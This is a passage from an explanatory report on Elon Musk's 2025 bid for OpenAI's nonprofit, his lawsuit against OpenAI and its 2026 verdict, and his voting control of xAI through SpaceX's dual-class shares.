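Toberoff wrote that the sale would not depend on borrowing from outsiders. He did not state how much each buyer would contribute, and he attached no proof that they had the money.

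### What the buyers would have controlled

The nonprofit's most valuable asset was its power over OpenAI's for-profit company, which employed the researchers and sold ChatGPT. Toberoff's price assumed that the nonprofit had "complete control" of its for-profit entities, as OpenAI had said publicly. Whoever held that power could choose the company's leaders, set its budget and decide which models to release.

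The nonprofit's board used its power over OpenAI in November 2023 to dismiss Altman as CEO, but took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Musk's group would have faced the same difficulty, because buying the right to run OpenAI would not have obliged the researchers to stay. Microsoft and other investors would also have kept their claims on OpenAI's profits, and Microsoft would have kept its contractual rights to the technology.

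Musk's share of control would have depended on an agreement that the buyers never published. If xAI, which he ran, had held most of the votes in the purchasing group, he would have controlled two of the leading AI laboratories. If the investment firms could have outvoted xAI, he would have needed their support. They would probably have given it on most matters, since his financial manager, Jared Birchall, later said that Musk and his circle had longstanding relationships with the investors.

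The 2025 bid would have given OpenAI's existing leaders less protection than Musk's 2017 proposal. The earlier plan would have given his three co-founders three of the first seven board seats and a veto over new directors, while the 2025 letter reserved no seats for anyone at OpenAI. By 2025, OpenAI also had some of the world's most capable models, whereas the company whose control the founders were negotiating in 2017 did not yet exist.

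The nonprofit would have survived the sale as a very large charity, as Piedmont Exedra's *Elon Musk’s $97 billion offer for OpenAI’s assets* notes. Its directors would still have had to use the money for charitable purposes, but the laboratory's new owners would not have had that duty.

In a public statement quoted by SiliconANGLE, Musk said OpenAI should go back to being a "force for good" that shared its code and focused on safety, and he promised that his group would make sure this happened. But the letter of intent did not mention open-source software or safety, or state whether the buyers would run OpenAI as a charity.

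The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pressed this point at the 2026 trial by getting Musk to confirm that xAI was a for-profit company and had not open-sourced its most current models. Savitt implied that Musk would have run OpenAI for profit too. That is likely, since investors who had spent $97.4 billion would have expected a return, though a for-profit company can still publish its models.

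### How a bid could raise the price without a sale

When Musk made the offer, OpenAI was planning to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in exchange for giving up control, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer*. The nonprofit would then hire its own staff and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

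Birchall later complained that Altman was "on both sides of the table" in deciding how many shares the nonprofit should get. The concern was reasonable, because Altman was CEO of the company that would gain its independence and also a director of the nonprofit, although he was only one of ten. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, could check whether the price was fair, but OpenAI's nonprofit had no market price to compare it with.

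In early January, Toberoff had asked both attorneys general for "competitive bidding to actually determine that fair market value", according to an Associated Press story in Value the Markets' *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion*. He submitted the bid a month later, in February.

This put pressure on OpenAI. The nonprofit eventually received about 26% of the new company. In February 2025, when investors were discussing a valuation of up to $300 billion, the same stake would have been worth up to about $78 billion.

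1. A 26% stake would have been worth $78 billion.
2. Musk's group was offering about $19 billion more, so an attorney general could ask why the charity should accept the lower amount.
3. To match the bid in shares, OpenAI would have had to give the nonprofit about 32%.
4. The additional 6% or so, worth $19 billion, would have come out of the stakes of investors and employees. Musk would have paid nothing.

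The next table repeats the calculation for other valuations. ITPro's *Elon Musk’s $97 billion flustered OpenAI* gives the first three.

| Value of the whole company | Worth of a 26% stake | Stake needed to match the bid |
|---|---|---|
| $157 billion (October 2024) | $41 billion | 62% |
| $260 billion (low estimate, February 2025) | $68 billion | 37% |
| $300 billion (high estimate, February 2025) | $78 billion | 32% |
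| $500 billion (October 2025) | $130 billion | 19% |

At any valuation investors were discussing in early 2025, the bid was worth more than the stake the nonprofit finally received. It was also reportedly far more than Altman had planned to pay (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk’s $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems*). One reason for the gap is that Musk's group was offering to buy control as well as a share of future profits. Buyers usually pay extra for control, and Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* argues that this premium was why the bid mattered. The nonprofit would also have given up control under OpenAI's plan, so it could reasonably ask to be paid for that too.

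A higher price would have hurt OpenAI because it needed to sell shares to new investors. It was reportedly close to raising $40 billion, mostly from the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Investors who had put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could also ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete its conversion within two years, according to Obsolete.

The bid did not require OpenAI's directors to sell. Rose Chan Loui, who studies nonprofit law at UCLA, told Fortune (2025) that a Delaware company that has said it is considering a sale must consider outside bids. If the directors wanted to pay the nonprofit less, she said, they would have to explain "why it's not worth that or that they're offering something better". But a nonprofit's board does not have to accept the highest price, because its duty is to the charity's mission. OpenAI's directors could argue that selling to a competitor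 would damage that mission at any price.

The offer was also weaker evidence of the nonprofit's worth than a binding bid would have been. Musk could withdraw it after looking at the accounts, and a high figure benefited him whether or not he paid it.

### From the offer to the refusal

Musk had been looking for partners the week before. On February 3 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, texted him to offer help with DOGE, the government cost-cutting effort Musk then led. Musk asked whether Zuckerberg was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP [intellectual property] with me and some others". Zuckerberg suggested talking live, and Musk said he would call the next day, according to *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match* (Rogelberg, 2026). Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent or joined the bid.

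If Zuckerberg had joined, two of OpenAI's largest competitors would have been buying it together. Years earlier, when asked about Zuckerberg, Musk had told an aide that no one company or person should control AI. He may still have believed this when he invited Zuckerberg, since Meta published many of its models at the time, but the invitation shows that he was willing to share OpenAI's technology with a very large company if that helped him buy it.

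Altman replied on X within hours that "we will buy Twitter for $9.74 billion if you want", and Musk called him a swindler. Toberoff said the group would match any higher offer, according to Capacity Media's *Musk’s $97.4bn bid to buy OpenAI falls short*. Altman told employees that OpenAI's structure prevented any one person from taking control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk-led group of investors makes nearly $100 billion bid for OpenAI*.

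Musk needed the agreement of the nonprofit's directors, who included Altman, unless a court or an attorney general intervened. If an ordinary company's directors reject a bid, the bidder can appeal to its shareholders, but a nonprofit has no shareholders.

On February 12 Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if the board halted the conversion. Otherwise, they wrote, the charity should receive what an independent buyer would pay (AFP's *Musk to pull OpenAI bid if it stays non-profit* (2025)). OpenAI's lawyers replied that the bid contradicted Musk's lawsuit, in which he argued that nobody could transfer the charity's assets for private gain.

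The board rejected the offer on February 14. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote, "OpenAI is not for sale," in a statement quoted in *‘OpenAI is not for sale’* (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025). In its formal letter, the board said that Musk's court filing added "new material conditions" and concluded that the bid was "in fact not a bid at all". The board also wrote that the proposal, even as first presented, was not in the interests of OpenAI's mission.

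The following week, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board, according to ITPro. OpenAI would need such a defense more after converting to a public benefit corporation, because a bidder could then try to buy enough shares to choose the directors. Special votes would let the nonprofit overrule other shareholders however many shares they held.

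### The October 2025 restructuring

In May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI dropped its plan for the nonprofit to give up control. It completed the revised restructuring that October, and the for-profit company became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Microsoft, the largest outside shareholder, received 27% of the shares and kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, according to Rogelberg.

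The OpenAI Foundation has a minority of the equity but chooses the board. In January 2026 OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which was $33 billion more than Musk's group had offered. The Foundation also still had control, which it would have sold under his terms. But most of the difference in value comes from OpenAI's growth. At the February 2025 valuations, the same stake was worth less than the bid. The Foundation also holds shares that could lose value, while Musk's group had offered cash.

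People disagree about how much the Foundation's control means in practice. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer called it only nominal in his closing argument at the 2026 trial. Taylor chairs both the Foundation and the company it governs, according to ABC7 News, and people who hold both posts may be slow to overrule their own decisions. An expert witness at the trial, who had studied other charities with for-profit subsidiaries, found that most had less control over those subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit has over its own, according to Local News Matters.

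The Foundation has strong legal powers, but it may seldom use them against a company whose board has the same chair. The powers matter more to a future bidder than how often the Foundation uses them. Anyone who wants to control OpenAI still has to persuade the Foundation's directors, because buying shares from the other owners would not be enough.

How much the bid contributed to this outcome is unclear. The attorneys general were already reviewing the conversion, and OpenAI credited its talks with them for the change. But the Financial Times report suggests that the bid made the directors think harder about keeping votes in the nonprofit's hands. If so, Musk's bid helped strengthen the nonprofit, which had just refused to sell to him.

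### Why Musk made the bid

Some evidence suggests that Musk really wanted to buy OpenAI. He approached Zuckerberg privately a week before the offer became public, when doing so would bring him no publicity. His group included established investment firms, and he had sought control of OpenAI in 2017. Buying it would also have given xAI the models and researchers of its strongest competitor.

However, a determined buyer would probably have had committed money and a plan to win over the board. Musk's group offered neither, and two days later it said it would drop the bid if OpenAI stayed as it was. This better fits Musk's other explanation, that the charity should either keep its assets or get a fair price for them.

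Birchall gave that explanation when he testified on April 30, 2026. He said the group had wanted to "create a market bid that would need to be considered by the attorney general" because it feared that Altman would undervalue the nonprofit. Toberoff had made the same argument in his January letter, before the bid became public, which supports Birchall's account. The explanation also answers OpenAI's charge of inconsistency, since Musk could consistently say that the charity should not sell but that, if it did, it should get the market price. But Taylor told the jury that an attempt by for-profit investors to buy the nonprofit "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit", according to Hairsine.

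Birchall's testimony did little to support the theory. After the jury had left, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers questioned him herself. He did not recall discussing the bid with Musk, and he said the $97.4 billion figure had come from the lawyers. As far as he could remember, only Toberoff had produced the analysis behind it. The judge wondered how he could have helped raise such a sum and remember so little about the conversations, and she told him he was "not very convincing today."

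The Verge's account of the exchange, *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman*, adds that Toberoff admitted writing the note that prompted the question about the bid. *Musk fixer's testimony about $97bn bid for OpenAI will be struck* (Swift, 2026) reports that the judge struck Birchall's testimony about the bid the next day because he had no personal knowledge of it. An investor's valuation would have been better evidence of the nonprofit's worth than a figure from Musk's litigation lawyer.

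OpenAI says Musk wanted to obstruct it. In February 2025, Altman said Musk was "probably just trying to slow us down" (Entrepreneur, *Elon Musk Asked Mark Zuckerberg to Join OpenAI Buying Bid*). In April, OpenAI filed counterclaims that called the offer a "sham bid" and argued that Musk meant to hurt its fundraising and build a competitor that would take the technological lead "not for humanity but for Elon Musk" (The Hill).

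The timing fits this account, because Musk made the offer while OpenAI was negotiating with SoftBank and the judge was considering his request to block the conversion. If he meant the bid to scare off investors, it failed. OpenAI closed the $40 billion round at the end of March at a valuation of $300 billion.

On August 12, 2025, Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request to dismiss the counterclaims (Reuters, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*, 2025). At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so her ruling did not establish that the bid was a sham. The 2026 trial did not cover the counterclaims, which were still unresolved when it ended that May, according to The Mendocino Voice. The judge had blocked both sides from gathering evidence about the bid before the trial, so much of what Musk and his backers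 said to each other remains private.

Musk came close to accepting part of OpenAI's account. When Savitt asked him about the bid, he replied that Altman and Brockman had been "trying to steal a charity, and we were trying to stop them", according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*. Musk saw this as protecting a charity, but stopping the conversion would also have held back xAI's main competitor.

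The fair-price and obstruction explanations are hard to separate, because a high price would have both helped the charity and hurt the company. Musk could also have pursued both aims and a takeover with the same bid. If the board had sold, his group would have gained control. If it had converted at a higher price, OpenAI would have had less to offer new investors. If it had stopped the conversion, he would have got what he was asking the court for. The letter committed his group to nothing beyond its own expenses, so a refusal cost him little.

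## What did the lawsuit against OpenAI seek, and what did it settle?

Musk asked a federal court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a business, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and return the gains to the charity. These orders would have taken power from OpenAI's leaders without giving Musk any votes. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the court never decided whether his co-founders had broken a promise to him. The case made public most of the documents that describe the 2017 negotiations.

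### The claim

Musk gave about $38 million to a charity, and its leaders turned it into a business that made some of them very rich. He told jurors the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He argued that his donations were held in a charitable trust, so OpenAI could use them only for the purpose he gave them for. He also argued that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust.

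OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, The Decoder (2026) reported. They denied that anyone had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever.

Musk's conduct in 2017 complicated his case, since he had tried to set up a for-profit OpenAI and own most of it. He testified that he had supported a for-profit but objected when it overshadowed the charity, according to KTVU. That position is coherent, because a charity can own a business that funds its work. But Musk's 2017 plan gave the nonprofit no seats on the new company's board, so it also would have left the charity with little protection.

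### Which remedies would have given Musk power?

Musk changed his demands three weeks before the trial. In January 2026 he asked for $65.5–109.4 billion from OpenAI and $13.3–25.1 billion from Microsoft, according to *The Trial of the Century* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. The two upper figures total about $134.5 billion, roughly 3,500 times what he had donated.

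His expert, the economist Paul Wazzan, calculated OpenAI's part in three steps, which OpenAI (2026) described in a court filing:

1. Take the current value of the for-profit company.
2. Multiply it by the nonprofit's share of the company.
3. Multiply the result by the portion of the nonprofit's value that came from Musk's contributions.

OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion that month. If Wazzan started from a similar figure, he credited Musk with 50% to 84% of the nonprofit's wealth.

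The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, would have paid this money to Musk himself. Wazzan confirmed under oath that part of the Foundation's economic interest "would transfer to Musk". If the Foundation had paid in shares when OpenAI was worth $500 billion, Musk would have owned 13% to 22% of the company while running xAI, and the Foundation, which he said he was defending, would have lost at least half its stake. Musk still could not have chosen OpenAI's directors, because the Foundation has that power.

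In *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies* on April 7, Musk (2026) gave up any remedy "directed to benefiting himself personally" and asked instead for five court orders.

| What Musk asked the court to do | Who would have lost power or money | What it would have given Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold OpenAI permanently to safety, open research and broad public benefit | OpenAI's directors and managers | A way to challenge later decisions in court |
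| Remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both men as officers of the company | Altman and Brockman | No seat or post |
| Make the two men hand their equity and other gains to the charity | Altman and Brockman | No money or votes |
| Return other improper gains to the charity | Microsoft and other investors | No money or votes |
| Unwind the for-profit conversion | Investors and employees with shares | No votes, but a weaker competitor for xAI |

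Of the orders Musk requested, only the first might have given him continuing influence over OpenAI. He wanted the court to keep authority over any future product release, fundraising or corporate deal that affected OpenAI's founding commitments. Whoever wins an injunction can normally ask the judge to enforce it, so Musk could have challenged a new model or a share sale. This power would have been much weaker than a veto because the judge could have refused him, but even an unsuccessful challenge might have delayed a launch or worried investors.

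The other orders would have taken power and money from people at OpenAI without giving either to Musk. OpenAI's remaining directors would presumably have chosen Altman's successor. In this form, the lawsuit was less an attempt at personal control than the 2017 proposal or the 2025 bid. It could still have helped Musk commercially, since OpenAI would have lost its two most senior leaders and its main way of raising money. A duty to publish research would also have helped OpenAI's competitors, including Musk's co-plaintiff, xAI.

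OpenAI called the new demands an ambush. At a hearing in March, the judge had asked whether Musk sought the same remedy on all four remaining claims, and his lawyer had answered, "Correct, Your Honor." In April, Toberoff told The Wall Street Journal that the complaint had always been essentially about helping the charity, which is hard to reconcile with the January request. But Musk had also written in January that he would seek an injunction after the trial, and he had tried to stop the conversion in 2024. The main change was that he no longer wanted the money for himself. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI opposes Elon Musk’s “amended” notice of remedies* (2026) suggests that this probably sounded better to jurors, most of whom would have known that he was the world's richest man.

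The change created a problem with Musk's standing, meaning his right to bring the claim. In May 2025 the judge had ruled that he could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf. OpenAI argued that his April demands amounted to doing so, and that under California law only a director, enough of a charity's members or the attorney general could seek a director's removal. Musk relied on a California statute that allows a plaintiff with standing to seek a remedy for a breach of charitable trust. But the attorney general had brought both of the cases Musk cited to support removing directors.

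Musk's lawyers therefore had a difficult choice. With the January remedy, Musk was seeking money for himself, as an ordinary plaintiff would, but at the charity's expense. The April remedies fitted his stated purpose much better but looked like claims the judge had already dismissed.

It was also surprising to call unwinding the 2025 restructuring the most fundamental demand, because Musk had not tried to stop that restructuring before it closed, and his own nonprofit expert, David Schizer, had testified that his concern was with earlier ones.

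### From the first filing to the verdict

Musk first sued in a California state court on February 29, 2024. He withdrew that case in June and sued again in federal court on August 5. The federal case grew to 26 claims. In November he asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company while the case continued. She refused but offered a faster trial, and Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said his side would accept, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

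In August 2025 the judge dismissed three more claims, two of them for civil racketeering, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). In January 2026 she rejected OpenAI's request to end the case without a trial, Law360 reported. Four claims against OpenAI were then due for trial, but the jury received only two, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with the claim against Microsoft. The other two, both for fraud, would have tested more directly whether Musk's co-founders deceived him to get his money.

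The trial began with jury selection on April 27, 2026, and lasted three weeks. On May 18, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Bloomberg Government had explained before the verdict that the jury was advisory, so its findings would not bind Gonzalez Rogers, who would decide the claims and any remedies herself. She adopted the jury's finding the same day and dismissed the claims. According to The American Bazaar, she said so much evidence supported the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

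Statutes of limitations, which set deadlines for bringing a claim, gave Musk three years for one of his two claims against OpenAI and two years for the other, according to The Ringer (2026). OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk had happened before the cutoff dates, which were August 5, 2021 and August 5, 2022 for these claims and November 14, 2021 for his claim against Microsoft. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in March 2019, more than two years before the earliest cutoff.

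### What the verdict left undecided

The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so neither they nor the judge decided:

- whether Altman or Brockman promised Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit
- whether his donations came with conditions, and whether OpenAI broke them
- whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves at the charity's expense
- what Musk intended to do with the control he asked for in 2017
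- whether he sued to protect the charity, to help xAI, or both.

A court can dismiss a claim as late without deciding whether it is true, so Musk misread the verdict when he wrote afterward that Altman and Brockman had certainly stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" OpenAI cannot use the verdict as proof that it kept its promises either. The verdict does give some support to one part of OpenAI's defense, since the jurors evidently thought the events Musk complained about were old enough for him to have sued years earlier.

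After the verdict, Toberoff gave reporters a one-word statement, "appeal". Musk said he would go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). As of early December 2026, this announcement was the last confirmed step, and it is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. He may have had to wait, because a party can normally appeal only after the judge has dealt with every claim, and OpenAI's counterclaims about the 2025 bid were still open when the trial ended.

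The "fig leaf" remark has some basis in law. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the appeals judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's decision, not the jury's. But Diamond also thinks a jury makes a result look more legitimate, and the nine jurors in this case were unanimous. If Musk won his appeal on the deadlines, he would probably get another chance to argue that OpenAI broke its promises, but he would still have to prove it.

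### Who released the documents

The lawsuit's most lasting result may be the evidence it made public. Almost all of that evidence came from the two sides, and each chose what to release.

| Date | Who released it | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | OpenAI, days after Musk's first lawsuit | Emails showing that he had supported a for-profit |
| November 2024 | Musk's lawyers, as court exhibits | A larger set of the founders' emails |
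| December 2024 | OpenAI | More emails and messages, with a timeline |
| January 2026 | Musk's lawyers, then OpenAI | Extracts from Brockman's journal and notes of calls |
| April–May 2026 | Both sides, at the trial | The cap table, Zilis's messages and sworn testimony |

Each side obtained documents from the other through discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial. Readers therefore have some protection against one-sided accounts, because each side could publish what its opponent had left out. OpenAI did this on January 16, 2026, with the notes of a September 2017 call between Musk, Brockman and Sutskever.

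In a court filing, Musk's lawyers wrote that he insisted OpenAI "remain" an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". The second phrase comes from the notes, but the lawyers added the word "remain". In the notes, Musk wonders how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is a "B-corp or C-corp or something" (a C-corp is an ordinary American company). The lawyers made a remark about leaving the nonprofit form sound like a wish to keep it.

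OpenAI published the longer passage but read too much into it. It wrote in its commentary that Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", with both a nonprofit and a for-profit. In the notes, Sutskever mentions keeping the nonprofit alongside a C-corp but says he finds this less appealing than a new entity "beholden to the mission". Musk agrees that the new entity sounds better but adds that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form". Nonprofit control of the company is the central feature of OpenAI's structure today, and nobody in the notes proposes it.

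OpenAI also credited Sutskever, not Musk, with the idea of tying the for-profit to the mission. Sutskever stated the idea more definitely, but Musk had called the new organization philanthropic before Sutskever spoke. Musk probably wanted to move to some kind of company, cared about it being charitable or at least being seen as charitable, and had not worked out what the nonprofit would do.

Musk's lawyers presented the wish for a B-corp in Brockman's November 2017 journal as proof of a secret plan, but the longer extract also records Sutskever saying that his preferences were not fixed and that he could be happy with a nonprofit. The context does little to soften Brockman's "morally bankrupt" remark, which the lawyers quoted accurately.

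OpenAI also made cuts in the journal extracts it published and added emphasis to some passages. Three weeks later, it opposed a request for the journal from authors and newspapers in a separate copyright case, calling it a "severe invasion of privacy", according to Law360. Brockman may well have a right to keep his diary private, but doing so leaves the public with only the pages that the two sides in the lawsuit found useful.

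### How far to trust the record

Messages from 2017 are generally better evidence than testimony from 2026, because the people who wrote them did not yet know that the talks would fail, that OpenAI would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, or that they would face each other in court. By the time of the trial, Brockman had billions of dollars at stake, and Musk was running a competitor.

Musk's demand for four of seven board seats is among the best-established facts in the dispute, because he wrote it in an email and confirmed it under oath. Altman's 90% figure and the remark about Musk's children deserve less weight, because they depend mainly on later accounts by Musk's opponents.

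Even records from the time can be one-sided. Zilis's notes summarize other people's views, and the call notes are a participant's summary. Brockman wrote his journal for himself, so he was more candid in it about his own motives, but that doesn't make it more reliable about Musk's.

Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that neither side had produced a "smoking-gun" document or contract. Gonzalez Rogers said the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe". The jurors decided only that Musk had sued too late, so they never had to say whom they believed about 2017.

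Some of the gaps are visible in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, where black bars cover two passages in an email Musk wrote about DeepMind in February 2016 and the name of the correspondent who warned him about open-source AI that January.

Unrecorded conversations are a bigger gap. When Altman first suggested an AI lab in 2015, Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation", but the emails don't include what they said next. The founders also held much of the 2017 negotiation in person or by phone, so either side could have made promises that were never written down.

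## How much control does Musk hold over xAI?

Musk has almost complete control of xAI. He is chief executive and chairman of its parent company, SpaceX, and held 82.3% of SpaceX's votes when it went public in June 2026. Only the holders of a special class of shares can remove him from either post, and he owns more than 90% of that class. In 2017 he argued that new investors would soon reduce his power at OpenAI, but he would remain in charge of SpaceX even if it issued billions of new shares or he sold most of his own.

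### From benefit corporation to SpaceX subsidiary

X.AI Corp. was formed in Nevada on March 9, 2023, according to the state's business records (SilverFlume, *Filing History*, 2023). Musk recruited eleven researchers and engineers as co-founders. This time he did not need the agreement of an existing charity or its board.

xAI began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada law also required it to have an outsider assess its progress each year and to publish a report.

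xAI gave up this status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which draws on CNBC's reading of state records. It had not delivered the annual reports. Musk had first sued OpenAI less than three months earlier, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. In May 2025 Marc Toberoff, his lawyer in that dispute, was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation, so he may not have known about the change.

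The change took away nobody's vote, because Musk would have chosen the directors either way. But it ended xAI's duty to publish a yearly account of its effects on the public. Musk can fairly reply that xAI never took charitable donations, which were the basis of his case against OpenAI.

On March 28, 2025, xAI bought the social network X in a deal that Musk said valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. SpaceX then bought xAI on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, treats both deals as transactions "between entities under common control". In accounting, this means that the same owner controls both sides of the deal.

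Musk was therefore effectively the buyer and the seller in both deals. The companies' other shareholders had money at stake in the prices, but there was no independent owner to bargain over them. Eight years earlier, his three OpenAI co-founders had blocked his plan to move OpenAI into Tesla, but nobody at xAI was in a position to block these deals.

### Ten votes a share

SpaceX's Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. SpaceX told investors that Musk would have 82.4% of the votes after the listing, or 82.3% if the banks handling the sale used their option to buy another 83 million shares. The banks bought all the additional shares, and SpaceX completed the sale on June 15. The share counts in the prospectus lead to the same result.

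| | Musk (millions) | Everyone, including Musk (millions) | Musk's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 849 | 7,464 | 11.4% |
| Class B shares | 5,219 | 5,696 | 91.6% |
| All shares | 6,069 | 13,159 | 46.1% |
| Votes | 53,040 | 64,420 | 82.3% |

Even the 46% figure overstates Musk's ownership, because it includes 1,302 million Class B shares he has not yet earned. Without those, he owned about 42% before the listing and about 40% after it. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) also put his equity at about 42% in April.

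The prospectus also lists his share of the votes before the listing as 85.1%, but that figure includes 350 million Class B shares that he had options to buy, and the 82.3% figure for after the listing does not. Comparing the two therefore overstates how much voting power he gave up. Without the options, his share fell from about 83.2% to 82.3%. At the expected price of $135 a share, buyers in the listing paid about $86 billion and received 1% of the votes.

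Musk's unearned shares come from two pay awards. He earns the larger one, a billion shares, in stages as SpaceX's market value rises to $7.5 trillion, but only if the company also establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The other award, 302 million shares, depends on both SpaceX's market value and the company building data centers away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year.

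Musk can already vote all of these unearned SpaceX shares, which carry a fifth of the company's votes. At Tesla, his unearned shares cannot help him win a vote. He doesn't need the unearned shares to control SpaceX for now, because he would have 78% of the votes without them.

### The board and the removal rule

Class B holders elect 51% of SpaceX's directors, rounded up to a whole number, and can remove them with or without a reason. All voting shareholders together elect the rest. Musk has a majority in both votes, so he can choose the whole board.

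The Class B rule alone would give him more lasting power than his September 2017 proposal for OpenAI, which would have given him a fixed four seats on a board that was supposed to grow.

| Directors | Musk's seats under the 2017 plan | Seats that Class B elects at SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 12 | 4 | 7 |
| 16 | 4 | 9 |

On a board of seven, the 2017 and SpaceX arrangements both give Musk a four-to-three majority. Under the 2017 arrangement he would have lost that majority by admitting an eighth director, but at SpaceX he keeps a majority however large the board becomes.

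SpaceX named eight directors in its prospectus, including Musk. One is Luke Nosek, who tried to buy DeepMind with Musk in 2013. Another is Antonio Gracias, whose investment firm, Valor, joined the 2025 bid for OpenAI. A third, Ira Ehrenpreis, also sits on Tesla's board. SpaceX planned to put all three on the committee that handles executives' pay and proposes new directors.

Nasdaq normally requires every member of such a committee, and most of the board, to be independent. SpaceX is exempt from both rules because it is a controlled company, but it still counts Nosek and Ehrenpreis as independent. They may meet Nasdaq's definition, but Musk can remove them at any time, which gives them a strong reason not to oppose him.

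A company's board can ordinarily dismiss its chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but SpaceX's charter does not allow its board to dismiss Musk. Removing him as a director, CEO or chairman requires the approval of a majority of the Class B votes. He holds more than 90% of those votes, so he cannot be removed without his consent.

In July 2025 Musk told Tesla's investors that their board should be able to fire him if he went "crazy". The board of SpaceX, which makes Grok, has no such power. A court could still order him to act or to stop, and regulators have their usual authority. His researchers can leave and customers can use another chatbot, but none of these checks gives anyone else the right to run the company.

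### What could end his control

At OpenAI in 2017, Musk would have lost his majority of the shares once new investors held about 2.3% of the company. Issuing new shares would dilute his control of SpaceX much more slowly. Its charter authorizes 36.1 billion Class A shares, almost five times as many as existed after the listing. If the company issued all the rest to other people, Musk would still have 57% of the votes. It can issue new Class B shares only to him, his family and certain entities permitted by the charter.

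Selling shares would reduce his votes faster, because a Class B share normally becomes a one-vote Class A share when its owner sells it. But his power to choose most of the directors, and to keep his job, depends only on having a majority of Class B. Other people own about 477 million of those shares. The prospectus figures make an odd result possible:

1. Musk sells every share that he has fully earned, and keeps only the 1,302 million that he hasn't.
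2. The Class B shares he sells turn into Class A. About 1,779 million Class B shares remain, and he has 73% of them.
3. His share of all the votes falls to about 45%, so he can no longer choose the remaining directors alone.
4. He still elects most of the board, and nobody can dismiss him without his consent.

He would then run SpaceX with shares he would fully own only after the Mars colony and the space data centers existed. He would have to stay employed to keep the shares, but he would also control the vote on whether he stayed. There is no sign that Musk plans to sell on this scale. But SpaceX tells investors that his large stake gives him an incentive to help the company succeed, and the voting rules would let him keep control after giving up most of that stake.

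Musk's death would not necessarily end the arrangement either. Class B shares keep their ten votes each when they pass to family members and in some estate-planning transfers. The class can elect most of the board as long as a single Class B share exists. Musk could therefore leave control of SpaceX to his children, though the rule against removing the CEO protects only him. Altman recalled that in 2017 Musk raised the idea of leaving control of OpenAI to his children.

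### The arguments over founder control

Public pension funds have long objected to unequal voting rights that never expire. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which includes many of these funds, asked the American stock exchanges to make newly listed companies end such voting rights within seven years. Many pension funds own shares in nearly every large company and hold them for decades. If they dislike how a company is run, they are less likely to sell than to vote against its directors or, occasionally, to sue.

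Other shareholders' votes cannot change the result at SpaceX, and suing is difficult because it requires a stake of at least 3%, which was worth about $53 billion at the listing price. DiNapoli, of New York State's pension fund, called the same minimum impractical at Tesla.

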